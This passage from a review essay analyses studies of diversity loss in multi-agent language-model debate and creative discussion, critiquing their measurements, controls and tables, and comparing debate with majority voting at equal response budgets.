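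Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless present a proof that diversity within sessions is necessary for diversity across them. Its main step is to assume that once the agents in each session become alike, the outputs of separate sessions become alike too. This assumption fails if each session settles on a different story, just as separate groups in Choi and colleagues' urn model can drift towards different answers. It is still plausible for copies of one model, which may tend towards the same ideas every time, but only experiments can confirm it.

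### A small loss of variety in creative debate

Nguyen and colleagues ran Du's protocol with five copies of one model and two rounds of revision. Because majority voting doesn't work for essays, another copy of the model picked the best final text. The 1,150 prompts covered scientific ideas based on one keyword, argumentative essays, ways to solve practical problems with everyday objects, and creative writing. Each method ran 15 times per prompt. The researchers measured diversity over sets of five outputs using the Vendi Score, which is the effective number of different texts and could therefore range from 1 to 5. A much larger model graded quality.

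The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Method | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Vendi Score, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Gemma-3-12B | Vendi Score, Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five first texts, no debate | 71.2 | 1.96 | 79.3 | 2.16 |
| One model revising alone | 72.3 | 1.99 | 81.2 | 2.18 |
| Debate | 77.8 | 1.91 | 83.2 | 2.08 |
| Debate with professions as personas | 78.1 | 2.01 | 83.0 | 2.20 |
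| Debate with Nguyen's remedy | 77.8 | 2.41 | 82.9 | 2.56 |

Debate raised quality by 6.6 points for Qwen and about 4 for Gemma, compared with choosing among the first texts. It lowered the Vendi Score, which measures variety across sessions, by about 3% for Qwen, 4% for Gemma and 9% for the small Llama-3.2-3B. The outputs were already much alike without debate. Five essays by Qwen on the same topic counted as only about one and a half different essays.

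The judge's selection does not explain the loss of variety, because choosing among five first texts gave about as much variety as taking a single text. A single model revising its own text lost no variety on average, which suggests that the other agents' texts contribute to the loss. But the experiment lacks a control in which five agents revise privately before the judge chooses.

The prompt probably matters as well. Agents were instructed to filter out clichés in the others' ideas and to combine the best elements into a stronger concept. Doing this will make their texts more similar even without pressure to conform. Instructing each agent to improve its own idea without borrowing might preserve more variety, perhaps with a smaller gain in quality.

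### Fixed ways of thinking and fewer messages

Nguyen and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In identity drift, an agent loses its own approach as it reworks the others' ideas, because all agents have the same instructions and differ at the start only through random sampling. In majority pull, the most common direction gradually displaces rarer ones because every agent reads every text.

Their remedy counters drift by repeating, in every round, an instruction to each agent to think in a particular way: analytically, emotionally, critically, by analogy or practically. It counters majority pull with a program that compares the embeddings of the agents' texts and shows each agent only the two that differ most from its own.

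With both parts of the remedy, the Vendi Score was 26% higher than in ordinary debate for Qwen and 23% higher for Gemma. Diversity of wording rose by 24% for both models. Average quality was almost unchanged, although the score for Qwen's scientific ideas fell from 74.0 to 71.5. In a small check, human annotators judged the remedy's outputs more diverse than those of ordinary debate for 35 of 40 prompts, and they most often rated the two equal in quality.

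The measurements within sessions fit the proposed mechanisms, but only as indirect evidence. Personas such as economist and lawyer made the first texts more varied, but the variety then fell about as fast as in ordinary debate. It fell more slowly with the fixed ways of thinking, and most slowly with the filter alone. A direct test would measure drift by comparing each agent's later texts with its first, and majority pull by checking whether agents move towards the largest cluster of ideas.

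Another test measured the effects of some parts of the remedy separately. On scientific ideas, ordinary debate scored 2.47. Agents with fixed ways of thinking scored 2.75 when they read the two most similar texts, 2.88 when they read two randomly chosen texts, and 3.04 when they read the two most different texts. About 70% of the improvement from 2.47 to 3.04 therefore did not depend on choosing the most different texts.

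Some of the variety across sessions may also come from the judge. Every session contains the same five ways of thinking, so the outputs will vary if the judge picks an analytical text in one session and an emotional one in another. A comparison with the same five agents without debate would show how much of the gain comes from keeping the discussion diverse.

### Research proposals by students, leaders and experts

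In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) attribute a loss of diversity mainly to how agents interact. They studied the model, the agents' roles and the group's structure, using more than 10,000 research proposals. In most experiments, three copies of DeepSeek-V3 discussed a machine learning topic for several rounds, and one of them wrote a proposal. Each setting produced 1,000 proposals, from 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, so the scores measure diversity across sessions.

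Their main measure is again the Vendi Score. They also report the average distance in meaning between proposals, how far proposals lie from the average of the set, and the share of unusual word sequences. Five doctoral students in AI compared pairs of sets without knowing their origin. The Vendi Score agreed with the majority of students in 87% of comparisons, and the two distance measures agreed in 82% and 81%.

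At the model level, Chen and colleagues compare GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5.1's average score within a topic was 1.66 and DeepSeek-V3's was 3.09, and DeepSeek-V3 was more varied on all 20 topics. They attribute such gaps to alignment, the training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences, but models from two companies also differ in many other ways. When both models played groups of first-year doctoral students, GPT-5.1 scored 2.87 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.76, a difference that could be due to chance. The 3.09 figure is also doubtful. In the comparison, it is the score for a group of experts from different fields, but another table lists 2.20 for those experts, which would shrink the gap from 46% to about a quarter.

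The main result on roles comes from five kinds of group. The Vendi Scores here are higher because they pool all 20 topics. DeepSeek-V3 graded the proposals from 1 to 10.

| Group | Vendi Score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Senior expert, mid-career researcher and student | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
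| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The students' proposals were the most varied and the most workable, but the least novel. So a set of proposals can be diverse even if each one is fairly conventional.

### Does authority reduce variety?

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity, and their transcripts do show deference. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "building on", while open disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%. Collaborators' contributions were also closer in meaning to the leader's opening (a similarity of 0.63, where the maximum is 1) than students' contributions were to the first student's (0.44).

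However, groups with a leader produced the second most varied proposals of the five. Collaborators who defer to the leader within a session can still produce different proposals across sessions if the leader chooses a new direction each time.

The experts' prompts explain their low score more simply than authority does. The group has no leader, but its prompts always assign AI, biology and medicine, whatever the topic. Common words in its titles include "clinical", "biological" and "multi-scale", and three of its five sample titles on neuroscience combine multi-scale modelling with synaptic plasticity. The students' titles on the same topic range from attention mechanisms to memory replay. Assigning the same three fields in every session would make proposals similar even if the agents argued fiercely.

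In a separate test with peers, groups of senior researchers were slightly more varied than groups of juniors, at 3.02 against 2.89 within topics. Whether their instructions were firm or open-ended made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues infer that seniority reduces variety only when combined with hierarchy. As support, they cite scores of 2.29 for groups with a leader and 3.09 for groups without distinct roles. But another of their comparisons implies that groups without distinct roles scored only 1.66. Depending on which figure is right, a leader either lowers diversity by 26% or raises it by more than a third. The two figures may come from different prompts with the same name.

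### Group size and who reads what

When the group grew from three agents to seven, the average score within a topic rose from 3.09 to 3.32, with gains on 17 of 20 topics. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and interpret the drop in this ratio, from 1.03 to 0.47, as a loss of efficiency. The ratio is misleading because each score covers 50 proposals, one per session, whether the sessions have three agents or seven. There is therefore no reason to expect the number of different proposals to grow in proportion to the number of agents. The experiment does show that extra agents add little variety across sessions.

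Chen and colleagues also conclude that dense communication speeds up convergence, and that designs which preserve independence "consistently yield higher diversity". One such design is the nominal group technique, in which agents first write without seeing each other's texts. In one figure, these discussions begin with more variety than standard ones. But the final proposals do not follow this pattern:

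| Model and roles | All agents read the full history | Agents first write independently | Standard discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 | |
| DeepSeek-V3, first-year students | 2.24 | 2.20 | |
| GPT-5.1, experts | 2.82 | 2.53 | 1.66 |

Independent writing lowered diversity on all 20 topics for the senior researchers but made no clear difference for the students. For GPT-5.1, it increased diversity compared with the standard discussion, but reading the full history increased it more. In these results, less communication did not consistently preserve variety. The nominal group design also changes the point at which the leader speaks, so it does not isolate the effect of independent writing.

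The table supports a weaker version of Chen's claim, that interaction structure can matter a great deal. GPT-5.1's score rose by 70% when only the form of the discussion changed. But the choice of models matters too. A student group made up of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for three copies of DeepSeek, and was more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. The evidence does not establish structure as the main cause. Chen and colleagues also wrote a prompt for a lone agent going through the same procedure but do not report a diversity score for it, so it is unclear whether discussion reduced variety at all.

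Chen et al. found that variety within a session rose over the rounds as the discussion settled on a general direction, the opposite of what Nguyen found. This may be because Chen's agents take turns adding points to a discussion, while Nguyen's rewrite complete texts and try to combine the best parts.

### A thousand rounds without a topic

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied much longer conversations in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. Three copies of a model talked for 1,000 rounds without a topic, task, assigned role or any outside information. Each copy had recent messages in its prompt and could retrieve older ones from a memory. They ran three such conversations for each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

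The researchers divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and compared the blocks' embeddings. The average distance between the last 500 rounds and the first ten was 0.192, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The distance from the starting point grew at first and then levelled off. Separate conversations between copies of the same model also stayed close to each other in meaning, which supports the assumption behind Nguyen's proof, at least for conversations without a topic.

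Meanwhile, the running total of different words kept growing. This is weaker evidence of varied wording than it seems, because such a total can never fall. Another measurement shows that words that were rare early in a conversation tended to disappear later, while common ones remained.

The conversations mostly reached a low level of variety quickly and stayed there, so "collapse" is a strong word for the change over time. Kong and colleagues also divided the Vendi Score by the number of texts, which gives a maximum of 1. This score fell by only 0.020 from the early part of the conversations to the late part (95% interval 0.003 to 0.038).

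The gap between models and people is much larger. Kong and colleagues took six open-ended discussions from Reddit and had four models continue conversations on the same topics to the same length. The human discussions moved 0.140 farther from their starting points, and their normalized Vendi Score was 0.313 higher, which is equivalent to about six more effectively distinct passages in a set of twenty. But Reddit users bring in news and personal experience throughout a discussion, while the models could draw only on their training and the conversation so far. The gap therefore doesn't show that people would still do better than the models without new outside information.

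### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen kinds of intervention, usually in conversations of 200 rounds:

- For text generation, they changed the temperature and the length limit, and used a method that avoids repeating earlier text.
- They removed the memory, made retrieval from it more varied, and rewrote the prompts, in one case with detailed personas based on well-known scholars.
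- They mixed different models, changed the number of agents, and used two other software frameworks for running the conversations.
- They replaced the models with versions that refuse fewer requests, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, and trained a model with rewards for diverse output.
- They inserted unrelated material every 30 rounds.

None of these reliably produced a wider range of coherent content. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave Phi-4 about 36 times as many different words, but its embedding distance from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Text at that temperature is probably close to random, and an embedding model may treat one random text much like another. Training for diversity significantly increased the distance between separate conversations, but only because each one degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense. Embedding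 distance is therefore a poor measure of diversity when the text is incoherent.

The failures are also less conclusive than their number suggests. Most conditions had only three conversations per model, and the statistical tests, which corrected for many comparisons, could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Kong and colleagues accept that other versions of these methods might work.

### Which explanations remain

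The results weakened support for two common explanations, sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking) and safety training. Adjusting Llama-3-8B's internal activity cut its measured compliance by 58% but did not make its conversations more varied. Two models that volunteers had modified to refuse less showed the same pattern. Kong and colleagues conclude only that neither cause has been shown to be necessary. They are right to be cautious, because the sycophancy experiment used one small model, and a model that refuses less may still keep the effects of its other training.

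A single model that kept reading its own output also drifted at first and then levelled off, so the pattern does not require other agents. It resembles degeneration of thought, although here the model has no answer to defend.

Kong and colleagues suspect that the cause is a feedback loop in which a model's output becomes part of its next prompt, and phrases that are frequent there become more likely to be repeated. They replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B and examined the parts of its attention that look up an earlier sequence and promote whatever followed it. The old continuation was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of 759 such cases, and this lookup grew modestly stronger over the conversation. These results fit the explanation but are only correlational. Disabling those parts of the attention and checking whether variety recovers would test it more directly.

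The models did not all converge, and each seems to settle into its own habits. Even in the long conversations, a program that guessed which of five models had written a passage gave the correct model an average probability of 0.97 for passages by GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.99 for passages by Claude Sonnet 5.

These results assume that embedding distance tracks meaning. To check this, Kong and colleagues had two other language models rate 200 pairs of conversation blocks for similar meaning and shared topics, without seeing the distances. This check makes an error in the embeddings less likely, but the raters might make the same errors as the embedding model. Chen's human check used the same embedding model, so it offers some independent support, though it covered research proposals rather than rambling conversations.

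### Debates that end after a few rounds

Kong's results are of almost no use for studying the opening rounds of a factual debate, because the first measurement combines rounds 1 to 10 and most factual debates would end before round 10. The conversations also have no question to answer, so there is no accuracy to compare with the loss of variety.

Chen and colleagues do not claim that their results apply to mathematics or other tasks with a correct answer. They found less variety in physics and policy tasks even before they changed the structure of the group, and they consider less variety appropriate where facts limit the options.

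Nguyen's experiment is the closest to a factual debate, since it uses the same protocol and only two revisions. It shows that agents can become more alike over two revisions while their work improves. That improvement may not carry over to factual debate, because an agent can merge two story ideas into a better one but cannot merge answers A and B. Nguyen and colleagues similarly note that Choi's martingale theorem does not apply to stories, because it assumes a fixed set of possible answers. Their quality scores also measure a judge's preferences, so a polished essay can score well and still be wrong.

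Showing each agent the messages that differ most from its own could even do harm on factual questions, because it gives rare answers disproportionate attention. This helps if a lone agent has found the right answer, but if most agents are right, it draws attention to mistakes.

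## Trials of ways to keep answers diverse

Trials of ways to keep answers diverse can also test whether groups of models make mistakes because their answers have become too alike. If they do, keeping the answers varied should make the groups more accurate. Few trials provide this evidence, because the procedure has to change how much the answers vary without also helping in some other way, such as giving the group more attempts or a better method of choosing between answers.

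### Varied first answers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, the researchers drew ten answers from one model and used a program to choose five of them to start an otherwise ordinary debate. The program adds one answer at a time, always taking the one that most increases the number of distinct answers. If the ten answers are seven As, two Bs and a C, the chosen five will include A, B and C.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with five agents and four revisions. In other conditions, they trained the models either to state and use confidence or simply to pick the best answer. The table averages their scores over six question sets: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions.

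| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote in round 0 | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Varied answers, trained to pick the best | 74.0% | 70.0% |

Varied first answers made debate 4.6 points more accurate for Qwen and 2.8 points for Llama. Most of that gain only recovered accuracy lost in ordinary debate, leaving Qwen 0.65 points and Llama 1.05 points above the round 0 vote. On MMLU, debate with varied first answers scored more than two points below that vote with both models.

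The procedure raised the average number of distinct answers among the five from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama. Oracle accuracy rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama. If these figures are right, the groups failed to choose most of the right answers that the selection had added.

But the oracle figures look too high. A single Qwen answer was right 75.3% of the time, and five random answers included a right one 79.2% of the time, so the other four added 3.9 points. Each further independent answer adds less than the one before, because the questions still unsolved are harder. Five more answers could therefore add at most 4.9 points, bringing the total to 84.1%, and five chosen from those ten can't include a right answer more often than all ten do. The reported 91.0% may come from different questions or prompts.

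The researchers also found that debate helped slightly more on questions with more varied first answers. The correlations were 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, so diversity accounts for about 0.5% and 0.04% of the variation in the gain from debate. Difficulty may explain even this weak link, because harder sets of questions produced more varied answers and also leave more wrong majorities for a debate to correct.

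### Removing similar messages

Estornell and Liu changed what the agents read between rounds in three ways. Diversity pruning keeps the responses whose embeddings are farthest apart, similar to the filter that Nguyen and colleagues used for creative work. Quality pruning keeps the responses whose embeddings are closest to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in a response, refutes them, and corrects the response with as few changes as possible. The agents read the corrected version in the next round.

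Six copies of a model debated for ten rounds. The table shows scores averaged over GPT-3.5, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

| Test | Ordinary debate | Diversity pruning | Quality pruning | Refutation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 78.0% | 77.5% | 79.0% | 77.8% | 79.5% |
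| MMLU | 64.0% | 59.5% | 61.5% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 55.3% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| Arithmetic | 38.3% | 36.3% | 36.8% | 44.0% | 44.5% |
| Average | 58.9% | 56.2% | 57.3% | 60.9% | 62.5% |

Used alone, diversity pruning scored below ordinary debate in 13 of the 16 pairings of model and test, tied in two and scored higher in one. It did make agents less likely to follow the majority in a separate trial, in which Estornell and Liu told some agents to argue for a chosen answer and measured how often agents that read those arguments then gave that answer. Agents that conformed less were therefore not more accurate, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conformity causes most of the errors.

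Part of the drop in accuracy may come from having fewer messages to read, since quality pruning also lowered accuracy. A control that removes messages at random would separate this effect from that of favouring unusual messages. In arithmetic, embeddings hardly distinguish one calculation from another, so both kinds of pruning may be close to random.

Refutation was the only one of the three that raised average accuracy by itself, and in arithmetic it produced nearly all of the combination's gain. It adds a search for errors and doesn't try to preserve variety. On MMLU, however, the combination beat refutation alone by 2.5 points, so pruning may help there when the model also corrects the remaining messages.

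### Keeping the majority's answer

Choi and colleagues did the opposite and made agents favor the majority's answer. In the Conformist variant, an agent whose answer matched the majority in the previous round keeps it. In Follower, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer and otherwise writes a new response. Another variant uses the answer key to lock an agent's answer as soon as it is right. No real system could do this, but it gives an idea of how much results could improve if agents never abandoned a right answer.

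These are the scores of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B after round 5, with every agent reading every other:

| Method | All seven sets | Arithmetic | Other six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.8% | 67% | 71.5% |
| Conformist | 75.2% | 89% | 72.9% |
| Follower | 75.8% | 90% | 73.4% |
| Vote in round 0 | 76.9% | 99% | 73.2% |
| Right answers locked | 82.9% | 94% | 81.0% |

(The 70.8% differs from the 70.5% in their main results because the two tables give different scores for formal logic.)

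A group can do better by conforming more because the first majority comes from five answers written independently. It therefore combines what the agents know separately, whereas later majorities come from agents that have read each other's answers. Conformist preserves the earlier, more useful agreement. If at least three of the five agents give the same answer in round 0, they all keep it, so debate can change the vote only when no answer starts with three supporters.

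Conformist therefore avoids harmful switches mainly by preventing most switches, which explains why it approaches the accuracy of the vote without exceeding it. Outside arithmetic, Follower and the vote are only 0.2 points apart. Both variants also protect the group from faulty output, because an agent that keeps its answer doesn't have to write it again and so can't run out of space before stating it. Many of these agents probably did run out of space in ordinary debate, so some of the 22-point gain in arithmetic may come from this protection.

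The locked variant's 82.9% is less useful as an upper bound because it includes lucky guesses as well as the benefit of keeping good answers. An agent that gets a four-option question wrong can try again until it happens to be right, and an agent guessing at random six times would be right at least once 82.2% of the time ($1-0.75^6$).

The locked variant also provides rare evidence of harm from lost diversity. In arithmetic it scored 94%, five points below the round 0 vote, even though no agent could abandon a right answer. If the runs started from the same first answers, the most likely explanation is that agents with different wrong answers settled on the same one and outvoted the right answer. For example, if two agents are right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the right answer wins by two votes to one. If those three then agree on a single wrong answer, it wins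 by three votes to two.

### Confidence that tracks the truth

The second remedy in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* teaches agents which answers to trust. Each agent states a confidence from 0 to 10 with its answer. The researchers first trained the models to make that number informative. With $w$ for the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is proportional to

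$$z\log w+(1-z)\log(1-w)$$

When the model states a confidence of 0.9, it loses 0.11 if its answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. When it states 0.5, it loses 0.69 either way. A model that is right 60% of the time on a kind of question gets the best average reward by stating a confidence of 0.6.

After this training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 21.7 to 15.3 points for Qwen and from 25.7 to 16.7 for Llama. More importantly for debate, confidence became a better guide to which answers were right. The probability that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 0.5 by chance, rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. This is close to the condition under which the belief model predicts that debate will improve accuracy.

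The researchers then trained the models to revise their answers after reading others' answers and confidence. At first the agents learned to ignore the discussion and print only a final answer, so the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". Using these phrases shows that an agent has at least referred to the others, but doesn't guarantee that it has considered their arguments.

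Debates with trained confidence, which gave agents a better way to judge answers, beat the round 0 vote by 1.25 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. Starting these debates from more varied answers added only another 0.5 points for Qwen and nothing for Llama.

Models trained for confidence scored higher than models trained only to pick the best answer, by 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Both versions start from varied answers, and the difference shows that the gain doesn't come merely from extra training on questions of this kind. But the vote in the table apparently comes from the untrained models. Isolating the benefit of debate would require comparing the trained agents' debates with a vote on their own independent answers.

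### Training agents to agree

In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) train agents to disagree less. They use "debate collapse" to mean that a debate ends in a wrong decision, not that answers lose variety. On GSM8K, they scored uncertainty from 0 to 1 by combining the spread of answers over all rounds, disagreement at the end, and how easily the result would change if one agent left. The score averaged 0.67 in debates that failed and 0.09 in those that succeeded.

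Their training therefore rewards low uncertainty. For one agent, the reward for a debate is

$$r=\alpha r_{\text{intra}}+\beta r_{\text{inter}}+\gamma r_{\text{sys}}+\lambda r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{intra}}$ is high if agents keep their answers, $r_{\text{inter}}$ if they agree with each other throughout, and $r_{\text{sys}}$ if the group's result is clear and stable. The last term is 1 if the final majority is right and 0 otherwise. The weights differ between agents, so that those with a history of uncertainty get a stronger push towards stability.

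With all weights equal, a group that gives the same wrong answer throughout earns three of the four possible points, while a group that starts divided and reaches the right answer through debate loses points each time an agent changes its answer. Only the task reward keeps the training from teaching agents to agree on wrong answers.

Tang and colleagues report that debates trained in this way recover from collapse with over 25% higher accuracy than debates trained by other multi-agent methods. This gain can't show that diversity helps, because the method rewards agreement. The link between disagreement and failure also doesn't show that disagreement causes failure, because hard questions produce both. Training agents to agree could therefore remove a sign of likely mistakes without preventing them. The task reward may account for much of the improvement.

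Liu and colleagues use training on self-debate to make agents better at judging answers. By their theory, the training succeeds if it does this, whether or not the agents' answers stay varied.

### Twenty-three models with equal budgets

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* contains the largest test of whether diversity makes debate effective. The test included more than 5,500 debates and controls, using 23 open-weight models from eleven companies, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The tasks were 100 questions each for arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonSenseQA, and short biographies of 40 computer scientists.

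In the basic design, three agents each answer once and revise twice, giving nine responses. The control is a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model, with the same range of temperatures. The table averages the results over the 23 models. In the last column, each debater has a different persona.

| Test | One agent | Vote on nine answers | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
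| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 90.6% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.0% | 91.2% | 88.5% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| CommonSenseQA | 72.6% | 80.6% | 78.3% | 73.9% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% | 81.9% |

Debate beat a single agent by four points on average but did not beat the vote. The vote led debate by 2.3 points on CommonSenseQA, the only difference between the two that chance can't easily explain. Debate also took 1.6 times as long as voting and processed 3.4 times as many tokens. The debating agents wrote about as much text as the voters but also had to read each other's responses.

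For the biographies, a panel of other models checked each claim against a reference article. The control led by nine points, but it may have benefited from pooling claims from nine texts, while debate pooled claims from only three.

Agents' individual answers improved after they read each other's. Across all pairs of agent and question, 7.6% changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. But a correction doesn't change the result of a majority vote if most agents were already right. A vote on nine independent answers, which took the same number of responses as the debate, was at least as accurate.

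### Personas that change the prompt but not the answers

The researchers wrote 100 personas and ran their main tests with the 50 most unusual, which include a Zen master who communicates in riddles. For each model, they chose the teams of personas that differed most in that model's own embeddings. Their diversity score is the determinant of the matrix of similarities between the personas. For two personas with similarity $c$, it is

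$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

The score is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if their embeddings are unrelated. The researchers then built a ladder of eleven teams for each model, from the most alike to the most different. These are the effects of the two ends of the ladder compared with a debate without personas:

| Test | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
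| GSM8K | −4.3 points | −2.7 points |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonSenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

Personas lowered accuracy even when they were nearly identical, so differences between them can't be the main cause. The researchers suggest that small models use some of their capacity to play a role. Accuracy fell less for more capable models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

However, a team's place on the ladder had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how much its agents disagreed in round 0. The experiment therefore shows that more varied personas don't produce more varied answers in these models, so it can't show what effect more varied answers would have.

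The results also depend on which personas the designer picks. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B professions chosen to suit the subject. On GSM8K, the average agent's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 80.5%, but a vote among the agents still scored 93.7%, almost the same as without personas. On professional medicine, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate, up from 82.4% on its first vote. This gain is small and limited to one subject, but it is a reason not to judge all personas by the results of one, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

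### Temperature and mixed groups

In the 23-model test, voting on answers from a range of temperatures was 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than voting on answers from a single temperature, a gap that could easily be chance. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* reports that Qwen's average number of distinct answers fell slightly, from 1.45 to 1.42, when the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.2. Raising the temperature may have failed to add distinct answers because the model often gave the same answer in different words, or even in Chinese or Korean.

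Mixing models is a better test, because different models can have different abilities. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* formed 80 groups of three different models and compared each group's debate with a vote on nine answers from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). A second set of questions gave nearly the same result.

Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9% for groups made of copies of one model. In 19 pairings of group and task, debate beat the group's best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate raised accuracy over the best member by 13.5 points on average, but voting raised it by 16.4, so mixing models helped even without debate.

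Debate beat the vote in only two of dozens of comparisons, both times by a small margin. It won by 0.44 points in groups of three strong models, and by 2.8 points on MMLU in groups of five agents from four models, with the weakest model used twice. In the same groups of five, debate lost to the vote by 1.25 points on GSM8K. The test covers mostly small models, though, and debate between strong models may help more.

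### Transcripts that left no room for an answer

In the first version of the 23-model results, debate between copies of one model scored 1.84 points below the vote. Nearly all of that deficit came from a technical fault. The prompt and reply must both fit in a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn, so as the transcripts grew, some later prompts filled the window and left no room for a reply. The model then returned an empty answer, which the scoring program counted as wrong.

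The fault affected five models that write long chains of thought. In debates with seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of final responses were empty on three of the tasks. Leaving out the affected debates reduced the deficit from 1.84 points to 0.30, and rerunning them with a window of about 131,000 tokens reduced it to 0.06. These deficits cover groups of three, five and seven agents.

On the Diamond subset of GPQA, a different limit, on response length, made debate look better than it was. Debate led the vote by four points in a pilot with seven models and by 3.2 points with all 23, but the software had limited some reasoning models to 4,096 tokens per response. Models working alone often ran out of tokens in the middle of a derivation, while debaters could finish sooner by building on an answer they had read. With the full allowance, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

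The two faults had opposite effects, each larger than most of the differences researchers attribute to diversity. A decline in accuracy over the rounds of a debate therefore can't count as evidence of harmful agreement until someone has checked for missing answers. Researchers also need to check the control, because a limit that looks the same for both methods can affect one much more than the other.

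### What the other remedies cost

Most of the other trials compared a long debate with a short vote or with no vote at all. The number of responses per question shows how uneven these comparisons are:

| Remedy | Responses in the debate | Responses in the vote | Debate's lead over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied first answers | 30 | 5 | 0.65 and 1.05 points |
| Trained confidence | 25 | 5 | 1.25 and 2.5 |
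| Holding to the majority | Up to 30 | 5 | −1.7 and −1.1 |
| Pruning and refutation together | About 186 | No vote | Unknown |

(The figure of 186 counts two calls to a model for every correction. An ordinary debate of the same length would need 66 responses.)

No remedy in the table has beaten a vote that used the same number of responses. The leads of up to 2.5 points are small compared with what extra votes can add. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, going from three votes to nine raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The gain would probably be smaller on multiple-choice questions and when starting from five votes, but it could still cancel the leads.

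Trained confidence is the method most likely to still show a benefit in an equal comparison, and it helps mostly by improving how answers are selected. Refutation, which corrects messages instead of keeping them different, may also help mostly in this way. Neither necessarily requires a debate. A program could ask a trained model for 25 independent answers and weight each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence. A simpler version, which weighted votes by each model's accuracy when working alone, increased voting's lead over debate from 1.04 to 1.35 points in the mixed groups of the 23-model test.
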